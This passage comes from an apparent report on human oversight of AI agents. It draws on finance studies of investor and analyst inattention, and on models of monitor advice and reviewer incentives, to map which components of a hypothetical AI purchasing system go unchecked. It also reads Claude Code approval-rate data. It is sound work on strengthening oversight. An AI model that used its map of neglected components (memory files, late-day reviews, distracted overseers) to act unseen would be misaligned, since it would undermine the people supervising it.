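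Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. A simple case shows how it works. The AI makes an error with probability p, and a reviewer who makes an effort e between 0 and 1 catches the error with probability e. The effort costs the reviewer e²/2. If the company pays R for each correct result, a little more effort raises the expected payment by R·p for each unit of effort, and the reviewer stops when this equals the extra cost, at

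e = R·p

To get an effort of 0.5, the company must pay 5 per correct result when the AI errs 10 percent of the time, 50 when it errs 1 percent and 500 when it errs 0.1 percent. Paying only for results that pass a random spot check doesn't help. Yin and colleagues show that more complicated payment rules can slow the increase, but the payment grows without limit if it depends only on accuracy.

The proof assumes that payments can't be negative. A large fine for each missed error would give the same incentive and would rarely be paid, but few employers could make a purchasing manager pay for a bad order. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. In the simple case, planting errors in 5 percent of tasks with a bonus of 10 yields an effort of 0.5, however reliable the AI is.

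The theory assumes that reviewers know the error rate and care only about pay and effort. Real reviewers may also have professional pride or misjudge how good the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats such misjudgment as a separate cause of misdirected effort. Still, some evidence supports the general pattern. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an early experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse one stayed more alert.

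Better incentives also have side effects. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses that varied with the situation improved the joint performance of people and AI. But the bonuses also increased mental load, so people completed fewer tasks, and could lead people to rely less on the AI even where it was clearly better.

### Advice that replaces inspection

An overseer often sees an AI's assessment, such as a monitor's flag on a suspicious trace, before deciding whether to look further. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that even accurate advice can make decisions worse.

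Chen and colleagues model a person who interprets the advice correctly, updates their beliefs by the rules of probability and can then gather more information, which takes effort. The person weighs the value of a better decision against that effort. But Chen and colleagues judge the result only by the quality of the decision, on the grounds that the effort is often private and hard for others to observe.

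If there are only two possible states of the world, such as "the order is right" and "the order is wrong", advice never lowers the average quality of decisions in this model. With three states it can. In one example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who belongs to one of three groups:

| Patient | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | 3 |
| Low-risk | 30% | 1 |
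| Treatment would do harm | 60% | −3 |

Not treating has a value of 0. Without advice, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests, and the decisions have an average value of 0.364. Subtracting the 0.244 cost of the tests leaves 0.120. If an AI identifies every severe case perfectly, the doctor treats those patients, which yields 0.1 × 3 = 0.300. Treatment would harm two in three of the remaining patients, so the doctor treats none of them and no longer finds further tests worthwhile. The low-risk patients whom the tests would have identified go untreated, and the value of the decisions falls by 17.6 percent, from 0.364 to 0.300.

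The doctor is still better off, because their payoff after subtracting the effort of testing rises from 0.120 to 0.300. If the hospital valued the saved effort as much as the doctor does, stopping the tests would be justified neglect. Stopping does harm only if the hospital cares more about the patients than about the doctor's effort. A similar problem could arise if a monitor flagged every disastrous trace in the purchasing system. The manager might then stop skimming the other traces and miss the moderate errors that skimming used to reveal.

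Advice can also redirect attention without stopping it. In another example, a person sorts cases into three important categories and one routine category. Advice that makes the routine category seem more likely leads the person to pay less attention to telling the important ones apart, but the loss is only about 0.6 percent. Chen and colleagues constructed both examples to show that harm is possible, so neither number is an estimate of what happens in practice. They also show that as harmful advice becomes more informative, decisions can get worse before they get better. They eventually improve because advice that revealed the whole truth would leave nothing to inspect.

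People don't respond to advice quite as the model assumes. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants made less effort when they saw confident AI predictions, which supports the idea that advice displaces inspection. But they also gave the predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Chen and colleagues advise organisations to record both people's final decisions and how often they run follow-up checks after receiving advice. In the purchasing system, a sharp drop in the number of traces opened after the company installs a monitor would be a reason to read some of the unflagged traces.

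### A test for a neglected component

An overseer can classify an unread component in four steps:

1. Say from memory what the component did last week and what its last error was. If this is impossible, any belief that the component is reliable is only a guess.
2. Read a small random sample of its record, as it was before anyone corrected it and without looking at an AI's assessment first.
3. Estimate what errors like those in the sample would cost the company, including losses that the reviewer would never feel.
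4. Compare the loss that an hour of reading would prevent with the loss that the least useful hour of current review prevents. If the first is larger, the neglect is harmful.

The results for the purchasing system's four unread components are below. The rates are those from the start of this section, and the manager's current reading prevents loss at a rate of 2.

| Component | Rate the manager believes | True rate | Neglect |
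|---|---|---|---|
| Research subagent's trace | 1.5 | 1.5 | Justified |
| Nightly job | 1.6 | 1.6 | Justified, unless the company's stake is above 2.5 instead of the assumed 2 |
| Inventory connector | 0.8 | 4 | Harmful |
| Memory | 1 | 10 | Harmful |

A real overseer doesn't know the true error rates and has to rely on a sample, which can be misleading if errors are rare. If 20 traces contain no errors, the true rate could still be up to 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That evidence may be enough to leave a component alone if its errors cost a few euros each. For a connector that can place orders of any size, the overseer should read more traces before deciding.

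## What investors miss: linked firms, complex firms and repeated documents

Errors that nobody notices are not recorded, so it is hard to study what overseers miss. Stock markets provide better evidence because firms publish news on known dates, their share prices change every trading day, and professional investors have strong financial reasons to read carefully. Economists have used share prices to find out which kinds of public information even these investors overlook.

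### How a late price movement reveals neglect

When many investors miss a piece of news, the share price at first moves only part of the way, or not at all, and then drifts the rest of the way as they catch up. Old public news then predicts future returns, which it would not do if investors had understood it when it came out, because the price would have moved at once.

*Economic Links and Predictable Returns* (Cohen and Frazzini, 2008) treats such a drift as a sign of inattention only if the information is public before the price moves and is important enough that one could reasonably expect investors to look for it.

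In a typical test, researchers rank shares each month by the news in question. They calculate the return an investor would have earned by buying the shares with the best news and selling short those with the worst. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The researchers then subtract the part of the return explained by known influences, such as the movement of the whole market or the size of the firms. The remainder is called the abnormal return, and if it is reliably above zero, prices probably reacted late to the news.

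This method can detect only information that investors eventually act on. If they never acted on it, the price would never adjust and there would be no drift to measure.

### News about a firm's customers

On 8 June 2001, the golf company Callaway cut its quarterly revenue forecast from $300 million to $250 million, and its shares closed 30 percent below their price two days earlier. Coastcast, which made golf club heads, got half its sales from Callaway. But Coastcast's share price did not react, and analysts did not change their forecasts for the firm. On 19 July, Coastcast announced a loss. An investor who had sold Coastcast's shares short on Callaway's news would have made 20 percent in two months.

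Cohen and Frazzini show that this was part of a wider pattern. American firms have to name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales, and the researchers used these disclosures to identify 11,484 pairs of suppliers and customers between 1980 and 2004. Each month, they ranked the suppliers by how their customers' shares had done the month before. Buying the top fifth and shorting the bottom fifth earned an abnormal return of 1.55 percent a month, most of which came from bad news.

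They also measured how much of the reaction was late. In the month of the news, the gap between the top and bottom suppliers' returns was 4.2 percent, and it grew by another 2.8 percentage points over the next six months. The share of the reaction that came on time was therefore

4.2 / (4.2 + 2.8) = 0.60

The figure was 0.94 for the customers' own shares, 0.69 for larger suppliers and only 0.35 for smaller ones. Investors quickly understood what the news meant for customers like Callaway but were slower to see what it meant for suppliers like Coastcast.

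Mutual fund holdings provide the most direct evidence that attention matters here. A manager who owns shares in both the supplier and the customer has a reason to follow news about both. Among large suppliers that at least 20 funds owned, the strategy earned 2.70 percent a month when few of those funds also owned the customer, and 0.61 percent when many did. Other versions of this comparison found differences in the same direction, but some were not statistically significant.

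Fund managers who owned shares in both a supplier and its customer tended to trade the supplier's shares in the same quarter as the news about the customer. Managers who did not own both traded a quarter later, apparently in response to the supplier's own share price. They resemble an overseer who ignores a faulty connector until the final output looks wrong. However, Cohen and Frazzini could not rule out that the funds' purchases themselves moved the prices, because they had only quarterly or half-yearly data on the funds' holdings.

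News about a customer was worth knowing. A change in the customer's share price predicted the supplier's later sales and profits when the two firms traded with each other, but not when the same two firms had no trading relationship.

### Firms with many parts

News can also be hard to use because it concerns only one part of a firm. *Complicated Firms* (Cohen and Lou, 2011) compared single-industry firms with conglomerates, which operate in several industries. Its sample covers 1977 to 2009 and contains about 68,000 yearly observations of single-industry firms and 30,000 of conglomerates.

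For each conglomerate, they built an imitation out of single-industry firms. In their example, a conglomerate gets 40 percent of its sales from chocolate, 30 percent from tacos and 30 percent from light bulbs. Its imitation puts 40 percent of its money into chocolate firms and 30 percent into each of the other two industries. If chocolate firms gain 10 percent and the others don't change, the imitation gains 4 percent. An investor who knew the sales figures could do this sum in a minute, but the conglomerate's share price tended to lag behind the imitation.

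Cohen and Lou ranked the conglomerates by how their imitations had performed the month before. Buying the top tenth and selling short the bottom tenth earned 1.18 percent a month with firms weighted equally, and 0.95 percent with firms weighted by size. The effect was weaker when a conglomerate made most of its sales in one industry.

Conglomerates may differ from other firms in many ways besides complexity, so Cohen and Lou also followed firms that started in one industry and expanded into others. In the three years before the change, the imitation's return did not reliably predict the firm's own return beyond what was happening in its industry. In the three years after, the estimated effect was more than five times as large and statistically significant. This comparison is more convincing than the main result because it compares the same firms before and after they expanded.

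Cohen and Lou think conglomerates' prices responded late because it is hard for investors to work out what news means for a firm with several parts. They reject the explanation that investors were unaware of the news, since it had already moved the prices of single-industry firms, which are smaller on average. The delay was also no worse for conglomerates with fewer analysts or less trading, which would be surprising if lack of attention were the whole cause. In terms of the earlier formula, a conglomerate is like the research subagent's trace, which takes a lot of effort to read but would take less if it were presented more clearly.

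### Operations in distant countries

Huang (2013), in *Essays in Behavioral Finance*, applied a similar method to American firms with sales abroad. The sample runs from 1990 to 2010 and includes an average of 1,287 firms a month. On average, these firms made 44 percent of their sales in other countries.

Huang estimated the foreign news about each firm by multiplying the share of its sales in each country by the return of its industry there. Suppose a car maker gets 20 percent of its sales from Germany and 50 percent from Canada. If German car shares fall by 10 percent and Canadian ones rise by 2 percent, the foreign news is

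0.20 × (−10) + 0.50 × 2 = −1 percent

Buying the fifth of firms with the best foreign news and selling short the fifth with the worst earned an abnormal return of 0.80 percent the following month. The gains did not reverse over the next three years, as they probably would have if investors had been overreacting. When Huang repeated the calculation with the firms' American sales, the gains eventually reversed.

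The delay was longer for news from Asia than from Europe or English-speaking countries, and longer when foreign operations made up less of the firm's sales. It was shorter in months when the firm announced its earnings. The published version, *Thinking Outside the Borders*, attributes the delay to both inattention and a lack of understanding. The two are hard to separate, since someone who doesn't understand a market has less reason to follow news about it.

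### Small changes in familiar documents

Investors can also miss information in a document they receive every year. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018) studied the annual and quarterly reports of American firms from 1995 to 2014. The average annual report contained 44,430 words. Over the period, reports became about six times as long, and the number of changes from one year to the next grew twelvefold.

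The researchers used four measures of similarity to compare each report with the one from the same period a year earlier. One measure divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six words, so they score 0.83. The first sentence and "We expect weakness in sales" share two of eight, so they score 0.25.

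Buying the firms whose reports had changed least and shorting those whose reports had changed most earned between 0.34 and 0.58 percent a month, with larger firms weighted more heavily. The figure of up to 1.88 percent a month in the paper's summary comes only from changes in the reports' risk section. Cohen and colleagues describe their results for individual sections as suggestive, not definitive.

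Changes in a report's wording predicted losses because most changes were bad news. By an automated count, 86 percent were negative in tone. For example, the medical products firm Baxter published its 2009 report in February 2010. It used the word "recall" 50 percent more often than the previous year's report and mentioned one infusion pump almost three times as often. Baxter's share price did not move. About two months later, newspapers reported tighter regulation of such pumps and then a recall of Baxter's, and the shares lost more than 20 percent in two weeks.

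In the whole sample, too, prices did not react on average when firms published heavily changed reports, whereas in the study of suppliers most of the reaction came on time.

The delay may occur partly because reports don't print last year's text next to this year's, as financial tables usually do with figures. Cohen and colleagues found that the delay was concentrated in firms whose reports did not include phrases such as "compared to last year", which was true of about two thirds of reports.

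They also obtained download records from the American stock market regulator. When more of a report's readers had also downloaded the previous year's version, prices reacted more on publication and less afterwards. The later reaction was 22 percent weaker for a typical increase (one standard deviation) in the share of such readers. This evidence is less firm because the result was statistically significant for only two of the four measures of similarity.

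### Busy days and Fridays

Timing may matter as well as content. Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2009) found that investors react less to a firm's earnings when many other firms announce theirs on the same day, and that more of the reaction comes later. Cohen and colleagues ran a similar test on annual and quarterly reports. Their strategy earned 0.47 percent a month for reports published on days with more than 100 earnings announcements, and 0.30 percent for the rest.

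Only the first figure is statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that the two differ. If the estimates are independent, their margins of error imply that the 0.17-point gap is only about 0.6 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

The evidence on Fridays is also disputed. DellaVigna and Pollet (2009) argued that investors are distracted just before the weekend. According to Cohen and Frazzini's summary of an earlier draft, firms release worse news on Fridays and prices drift more after these announcements. Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko later objected that firms announcing on Fridays differ from other firms, so the weekday itself may not be the cause.

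An overseer could make the same mistake. If reviewers catch fewer errors on Fridays, they may be tired, or the company may schedule its most complicated jobs for the end of the week. Comparing the same job on different days would help distinguish these explanations, much as Cohen and Lou compared the same firm before and after it expanded.

### Categories before individual firms

Peng and Xiong (2006) predict that investors with limited attention learn about broad categories, such as an industry, before learning about individual firms. The formula for the attention threshold shows why. Suppose an investor owns one share in each of ten firms. An industry-wide change moves the portfolio ten times as far as a change of the same size in one firm. Variance grows with the square of the movement, so the stake is 100 times as large.

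Suppose λ is 2, and the reading cost and the stake for one firm are both 1. The threshold is then 1 for a firm and 0.01 for the industry. If the investor believes the variance is 0.5 for each firm and for the industry, the investor acquires 1.96 units of information about the industry and none about any firm.

Some of the results above fit this prediction. Huang found that an industry's return in a foreign country predicted the later returns of American firms in that industry that sold there, but the country's overall stock market return did not. Investors may have taken in the national news and missed the industry news. But a country's overall return may also be less informative about a particular firm's sales.

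Cohen and Lou found another sign that investors think in categories. When small investors were enthusiastic about an industry, the shares of single-industry firms rose and later fell back, but those of conglomerates in the same industry did neither. Being hard to categorise seems to have made conglomerates' share prices slower to reflect useful news, but it also protected them from fads.

In the purchasing system, a manager who has heard about faulty connectors might check every connector on the list but miss one that came bundled with another program. Memory is harder to reconcile with the theory. It affects every recommendation, as an industry affects every firm in it, so a manager with correct beliefs should learn about it early.

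### Other explanations for the returns

An abnormal return is evidence of neglect only if nothing else explains it. The profits may instead compensate investors for risk. Cohen and Frazzini's figure falls from 1.55 to 1.24 percent a month when they also adjust for past price trends and how easily the shares trade. There could be other, unidentified risks, but such a risk would have to be greater when few funds own both firms. In Cohen and Lou's study, it would also have to appear when a firm enters a second industry.

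Trading costs are a more serious problem. Cohen and Lou obtained cost data from the investment firm Nomura and recalculated the return on their strategy, counting larger conglomerates for more:

| Money on each side of the trade | Return per month |
|---|---|
| Before trading costs | 0.95% |
| 10 million dollars | 0.84% |
| 50 million dollars | 0.49% |

The last figure is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so some large investors may have noticed the delay but not traded on it because the profit would have been too small. This can't be the whole explanation, because analysts were late too, and issuing a forecast involves no trading. They tended to revise their earnings forecasts for conglomerates a month after revising those for the matching single-industry firms.

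The results could also be partly luck. A researcher who tests 100 worthless strategies at the 5 percent level should expect about five to look profitable, and journals are more likely to publish those five. Luck is a less likely explanation when studies of different kinds of news find similar delays, as these do. But the studies are not fully independent, because they use overlapping records of American share prices and Lauren Cohen is an author of three of them.

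McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied many such strategies and found that their returns decline after publication. Some of the original results may have been flukes. Investors may also have read the research and started trading on it, which would support the idea that they, like the seaweed farmers, had overlooked something before.

Returns can also fall before a study is published. With larger firms weighted more heavily, the return on Cohen and Frazzini's strategy fell from 1.96 percent a month in 1981–1992 to 1.27 percent in 1993–2004, before their paper came out. The size of these returns is therefore a poor guide to how much investors miss today. Comparisons within each study, such as between the same firm before and after it expanded, are better evidence of what makes information easy to miss.

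### From share prices to AI oversight

None of these studies involved AI systems, so the counterparts below are hypotheses for an overseer to test.

| What investors react to late | Possible counterpart in the purchasing system | A change that might help |
|---|---|---|
| News about a firm's customers | A change in the inventory connector makes the nightly job order too much | List which components depend on which, and have one person review both |
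| News about one part of a conglomerate | One bad price comparison inside an otherwise sound recommendation | Show separately what each source contributed |
| News from distant countries | A data sheet in a language that the manager doesn't read | Include such sources in every sample |
| Changed wording in a long report | A new or edited note in memory | Show the old and new text side by side |

The last row has the strongest support, because Cohen and colleagues found less delay both when reports pointed out comparisons and when readers had the old version to hand. It also takes little effort to try. If the manager had seen the April note next to the previous contents of the memory file, the rule about delivery times would have appeared as one new line rather than as part of a 2,000-word document. The manager might still not have questioned it. Later sections cover evidence on memory and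 connectors themselves, and how analysts divide their effort.

The comparison with markets is weakest on rewards. According to Cohen and colleagues, an investor who had noticed the changes in Baxter's report and sold the shares short could have made more than 30 percent within a month of the news. Anybody could have made that profit, and a few attentive investors with enough money can move a price for everyone. The purchasing manager has no such reward for finding the April note, and nobody outside the company is competing to find it first. Neglect inside an AI system could therefore last much longer than the months it typically lasts in a market.

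Firms also have to publish their results eventually, so Coastcast's investors learned about the lost sales in July whether or not they had thought about Callaway in June. Nothing requires a similar disclosure when the purchasing system leaves out the best pipette. The law also requires firms to name their largest customers, whereas a company may have no list of which AI components depend on each other unless an overseer makes one.

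A share price combines many people's decisions, so it can't show what any one of them read. To measure oversight more directly, the company could record when each discovered error first appeared somewhere the manager could have looked, and when somebody noticed it. If the system saved the delivery rule on 10 April and the manager found it on 12 June, the delay was 63 days. Comparing the average delay across components would show where problems stay hidden longest, but the average would be too low for the most neglected components because it leaves out errors nobody has found yet.

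## How analysts and shareholders divide effort across many firms

Analysts at brokerage firms publish earnings forecasts and recommendations for a list of firms, and large institutions such as mutual funds monitor the managers of the firms they own. Both have more firms to follow than they have time for. They are closer to an AI overseer's position than an investor who can simply avoid shares in a firm that is too hard to understand. An overseer can't avoid a component that the company already depends on.

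Analysts' forecasts are also better records than share prices. Each forecast carries an analyst's name and can later be checked against the firm's actual earnings, so researchers can compare the same analyst's accuracy across firms. Analysts and shareholders aren't perfect stand-ins for overseers, because analysts have some say in which firms they cover and shareholders can sell their shares.

### Analysts' favourites

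In *Analyst Effort Allocation and Firms' Information Environment*, Harford, Jiang and colleagues (2016) tested two ideas about where analysts work hardest. The first is that analysts concentrate on small, obscure firms, where their research would tell investors the most. The second is that they favour large, heavily traded firms, which bring in more commission and matter more to the institutional clients who rate analysts. The figures below come from the 2016 draft; the final version was published in 2019 as *Analyst career concerns, effort allocation, and firms information environment*.

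The researchers couldn't observe effort, so they inferred it mainly from accuracy. They compared each analyst's error with the average error of the analysts covering the same firm at the same time. If the average analyst misses a firm's earnings by 10 cents a share and one analyst misses by 8, that analyst's relative error is

(8 − 10) / 10 = −20 percent

A firm with predictable earnings therefore doesn't make its analysts look hard-working, because everyone in the comparison has the same advantage.

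The median analyst covered 14 firms. Each analyst's forecasts were, on average, 2.4 percent more accurate for the top quarter of their firms by market value than for the middle, and 1.9 percent less accurate for the bottom quarter. The total gap of 4.3 percent is about as large as the effect of 17 years of forecasting experience. It is small in money, though, at about a third of a cent a share, because the median forecast misses by 7 cents a share.

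Analysts can give the same firm very different priority. When one analyst has a firm in the top quarter of their list, only 37 percent of the other analysts covering it do. The gap also remained when Harford and colleagues compared the same analyst's forecasts for the same firm over time, as other firms joined or left the list. A firm can therefore lose an analyst's attention just because the rest of the list changes.

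Analysts who covered more firms than the median analyst had stronger preferences, with a gap of 3.7 to 5.8 percent, compared with 1.4 to 2.0 percent for the rest. Analysts also stopped covering 19.5 percent of their low-ranked firms each year, compared with 12.9 percent of their high-ranked ones.

Being low on many analysts' lists hurts a firm. One sign is the bid-ask spread, the difference between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share. The spread tends to be wider when some traders know much more than others. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in the proportion of analysts who ranked a firm near the bottom was associated with a 1.2 percent wider spread, which would take the average from 1.19 percent of the share price to about 1.20 percent. The firm's estimated cost of raising money from shareholders was also 0.9 percent higher in relative terms. These effects are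 modest, but similar in size to the effect of the number of analysts covering the firm.

Analysts with a larger gap between favourites and other firms were more likely to win a place on an annual "All Star" list and to move to one of the ten largest brokerages, even after the researchers accounted for average accuracy. The gap doesn't seem to have hurt their careers, but it may not have caused their success, since ambitious analysts may differ in other ways.

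The purchasing manager probably has similar incentives. The manager's boss sees the recommendations but never the memory file, which nobody is responsible for. If the company also put the manager in charge of a customer chatbot, the inventory connector would drop a place on the manager's list even though the connector hadn't changed. Adding a second reviewer who answers to the same boss might not help much, because memory could be at the bottom of both reviewers' lists.

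### Later forecasts in the day

Analysts also seem to do worse work after issuing several forecasts in a day. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018) sorted 386,924 forecasts from 2002 to 2015 by how many the analyst had already issued that day. Accuracy in the table below is the number of standard deviations by which a forecast beat the median forecast for the same firm.

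| Place in the day | Accuracy | Repeats the analyst's previous forecast | Lies between the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.48 | 57% | 28% |
| Second | 0.39 | 64% | 30% |
| Third | 0.24 | 74% | 32% |
| Fourth | 0.19 | 82% | 35% |
| Fifth or later | 0.11 | 90% | 38% |

These averages exaggerate the effect, because the analysts who issue five forecasts in a day may differ from those who issue one. When Hirshleifer and colleagues compared forecasts by the same analyst on the same day, accuracy fell by 0.067 times the natural logarithm of the forecast's place. The expected decline from the first forecast to the fifth is then

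0.067 × ln(5) = 0.11

In the table it is 0.37. The smaller estimate is more credible, but it depends on a minority of the data, because analysts issued only one forecast on 86 percent of the days.

Hirshleifer and colleagues attribute the decline to decision fatigue, a loss of quality after a long series of decisions. The decline could also arise because analysts start with the firms they know most about. The results hardly changed when forecasts made just after a firm had announced earnings were left out, but the researchers couldn't randomize the order of the forecasts and don't claim to have excluded every alternative. Hirshleifer (2020) acknowledges in *Behavioral Biases of Analysts and Investors* that the laboratory evidence for this kind of fatigue is also disputed. A large replication across several laboratories found no discernible effect.

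A manager reading the twentieth recommendation of the day might take similar shortcuts, such as repeating yesterday's verdict on a supplier or accepting whatever the system proposes. If the manager always reads recommendations first and connector calls last, the connector will get the least careful review every day. Shuffling the order would spread the careless reviews across components whatever their cause, while breaks would help only if the cause is fatigue.

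### When large shareholders look elsewhere

Kempf (2016) reports research with Alberto Manconi and Oliver Spalt, in *Essays in corporate finance and financial intermediation*, on what a firm's managers do when its shareholders are busy with something else. That research appeared in a journal in 2017 as *Distracted shareholders and corporate actions*.

The researchers couldn't observe attention directly, so they inferred it from the shareholdings that large American institutions must report every quarter. For example, two similar firms in the same industry might have different main shareholders, one that also owns many bank shares and one that owns none. A banking crisis unrelated to either firm will distract only the shareholder with bank shares. If the two firms' managers then start to behave differently, distraction is a likely reason.

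Kempf and her co-authors counted an industry as distracting if it had the highest or lowest return of twelve industries that quarter. A firm's distraction score is the average share of its shareholders' portfolios in distracting industries other than its own. The average gives more weight to shareholders who own more of the firm and for whom the firm is a larger holding. Suppose one shareholder has a weight of 0.6 and 30 percent of its portfolio in banks, while another has a weight of 0.4 and 5 percent in banks. If banks are the only distracting industry they own, the score is

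0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20

The score seems to measure attention. When it was one standard deviation (0.07) higher, 19 percent fewer people took an active part in the firm's conference calls, and institutions made 6 percent fewer proposals at shareholder meetings. The number of proposals from other shareholders was largely unrelated to the score.

With the same increase, firms were 29 percent more likely to announce a takeover, at about 1.60 percent a quarter instead of 1.24. They were 65 percent more likely to announce one in a different industry, a kind of takeover that often serves managers better than shareholders. The deals also seem to have been worse when shareholders were distracted at the time of the announcement, because the buyers' shares performed worse over the next three years. *Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions* (Manconi, 2016) also reports that firms with distracted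 shareholders were less likely to fire a chief executive after bad performance.

The comparisons are between firms in the same industry and quarter, so a general takeover boom can't explain the results. The results still rely on data about what shareholders owned rather than what they read. *Distracted Institutional Investors* (Schmidt, 2015) used records of individual trades and found that fund managers traded less in their other shares when many of their holdings were announcing earnings. Distracted managers also failed to close losing positions.

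Kempf points out that a firm's managers might attempt bad deals all the time and get more of them through when shareholders are distracted. The managers may not need to notice the distraction. The same could happen with AI components that never change their behaviour. Suppose the nightly job drafts ten oversized orders a week and the purchasing manager normally stops eight. If another system breaks down one week and the manager stops only four, six oversized orders go through instead of two.

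### Why it can pay to specialise

In the formula for the attention threshold, each further reduction in uncertainty about a component takes more attention, so it is usually better to move on to another component eventually. *Information Acquisition and Under-Diversification* (Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp, 2010) shows that an investor can have good reason to keep learning about a few assets instead. An investor who learns about an asset finds it less risky and buys more of it, which makes knowing about it more valuable because more money depends on it. A 2005 draft describes the result as a mixed portfolio, with some money in a diversified fund that the investor learns nothing about and the rest in a small set of closely related assets.

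Suppose two identical assets each have a variance of 1, and an investor has enough attention to halve a variance twice. If the stake in each asset is fixed at 1, the loss from remaining uncertainty is the sum of the two variances. If the investor can adjust the holdings after learning, then under a standard trade-off between risk and return, each asset's value is proportional to 1 divided by its variance, apart from a constant.

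| Use of attention | Remaining variances | Loss with fixed stakes | Value with adjustable holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve each variance once | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Halve one variance twice | 0.25 and 1 | 1.25 | 5 |

An investor with fixed stakes loses less by spreading attention across firms, while one who can adjust holdings gains more by specialising. But Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp find that the best strategy also depends on the investor's preferences and on what it takes to acquire information.

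Memory is closer to the case with fixed stakes, because it affects every recommendation whether or not the manager understands it. Specialising makes more sense when the manager can match a component's authority to their knowledge of it. For example, a manager who has studied the nightly job could raise its spending limit and keep the connector read-only. Investors who specialise protect themselves mainly by holding less of what they don't understand. A manager who specialises in the nightly job but lets the connector place orders lacks that protection.

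Specialists may also do better work. Another study in Kempf's thesis found that the same fund managers earned higher returns in industries where they had experience than in other industries.

A team of specialists can cover more than one person can, but only if they study different subjects. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp show in a technical appendix that investors in a market prefer to learn about assets that others aren't studying, so even identical investors end up with different specialities. Inside a company, however, somebody has to assign them.

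### Attention in recessions and booms

Shifting attention when conditions change can be good judgement. *A Rational Theory of Mutual Funds' Attention Allocation* (Kacperczyk, Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp, 2016) models fund managers who divide a fixed amount of attention between the whole economy and individual firms. In a recession, the economy becomes harder to predict and investors demand more compensation for risk, so news about the economy, which affects most of a portfolio at once, becomes more valuable. In a boom, managers gain more from studying individual firms.

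To test this, Kacperczyk and colleagues measured how well funds' holdings predicted surprises, since managers can act only on what they have learned. Holdings predicted industrial production better in recessions and firms' earnings better in expansions. Funds' risk-adjusted returns were also 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points a year higher in recessions. Managers' portfolios became less alike in recessions, even though fear of being fired might have led them to copy each other.

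This finding is compatible with the evidence on distracted shareholders. A fund may be right to concentrate on a crisis even though a firm it stops watching may make a bad takeover. Likewise, an overseer may be right to stop checking other parts of the system after an update to the underlying model shared by the coordinating model and the research subagent. But the connector can still place orders in the meantime, so the overseer should ask somebody else to review it or temporarily restrict what it can do.

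### Predictions for people who oversee AI

| Prediction | Support from finance | What to expect in the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Attention follows personal accountability | Analysts' more accurate forecasts for firms that matter to their careers | The manager reads recommendations that the boss will see and neglects memory |
| Familiar components get more attention | The theory of specialisation, and fund managers' better results in industries they know | A manager who used to run the warehouse checks stock figures more closely than web research |
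| Recent trouble attracts attention and takes it from other components | Distracted shareholders, and funds' shift of attention in recessions | After the nightly job fails, the manager opens more of its traces and fewer connector calls |
| Late items get less attention | Less accurate and more repetitive forecasts later in an analyst's day | The manager gives the twentieth recommendation a more superficial review than the first |

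The support for the predictions about accountability, familiarity and recent trouble comes from finance, not from direct tests on AI systems. The evidence on dangerous commands tests the prediction about late items more directly. Familiarity has the weakest support of the four, because higher returns in a familiar industry are evidence of better decisions, not of more attention. Familiarity could even reduce attention if the manager believes that a component hardly varies.

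First impressions may complicate the prediction about recent trouble. Hirshleifer reports that analysts who started following a firm after a good year for its shares stayed more optimistic about it than their colleagues for an average of 36 months. Analysts gave the most weight to their earliest and most recent experiences of a firm. A connector that worked perfectly in its first month might therefore keep its good reputation through a series of minor errors, until a serious one changes the manager's mind.

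Accountability and familiarity are hard to tell apart because the purchasing manager both answers for the recommendations and knows them best. The company could test which one matters by making the manager accountable for memory for a month, without changing the file or the screen. If the manager starts opening the file in the first few days, while it is still unfamiliar, accountability is the more likely reason.

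## How closely people read approval requests

Analysts' effort can be inferred only from the accuracy of their forecasts. People who supervise AI agents leave a more direct record of their effort each time they answer an approval request, by allowing or refusing one proposed action. In the purchasing system, for example, the inventory connector might need the manager's permission to place an order.

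Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests for individual actions but reject 39 percent of plans for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click through requests by reflex, which may be true, but an approval rate can't establish it.

### What an approval rate can mean

Let q be the share of requests that a person ought to refuse. The person refuses a share d of these bad requests and a share f of the good ones. The overall refusal rate is then

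q·d + (1 − q)·f

Three very different reviewers could all approve 97 percent:

| Reviewer | Bad requests (q) | Bad ones refused (d) | Good ones refused (f) | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Refuses at random | 3% | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Misses most bad requests | 1% | 20% | 2.8% | 97% |

When unsafe requests are rare, catching them hardly changes the approval rate. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 92 percent of the good requests and 55 percent of the unsafe ones. If only 1 percent of the requests had been unsafe, people approving at these rates would have approved 91.3 percent of all requests, compared with 90.8 percent if they had caught every unsafe one.

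People also refuse for reasons other than danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 65 percent said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task, and 34 percent when it was about to run a risky command. Some of the 3 percent of refusals in Claude Code are therefore probably attempts to redirect the agent.

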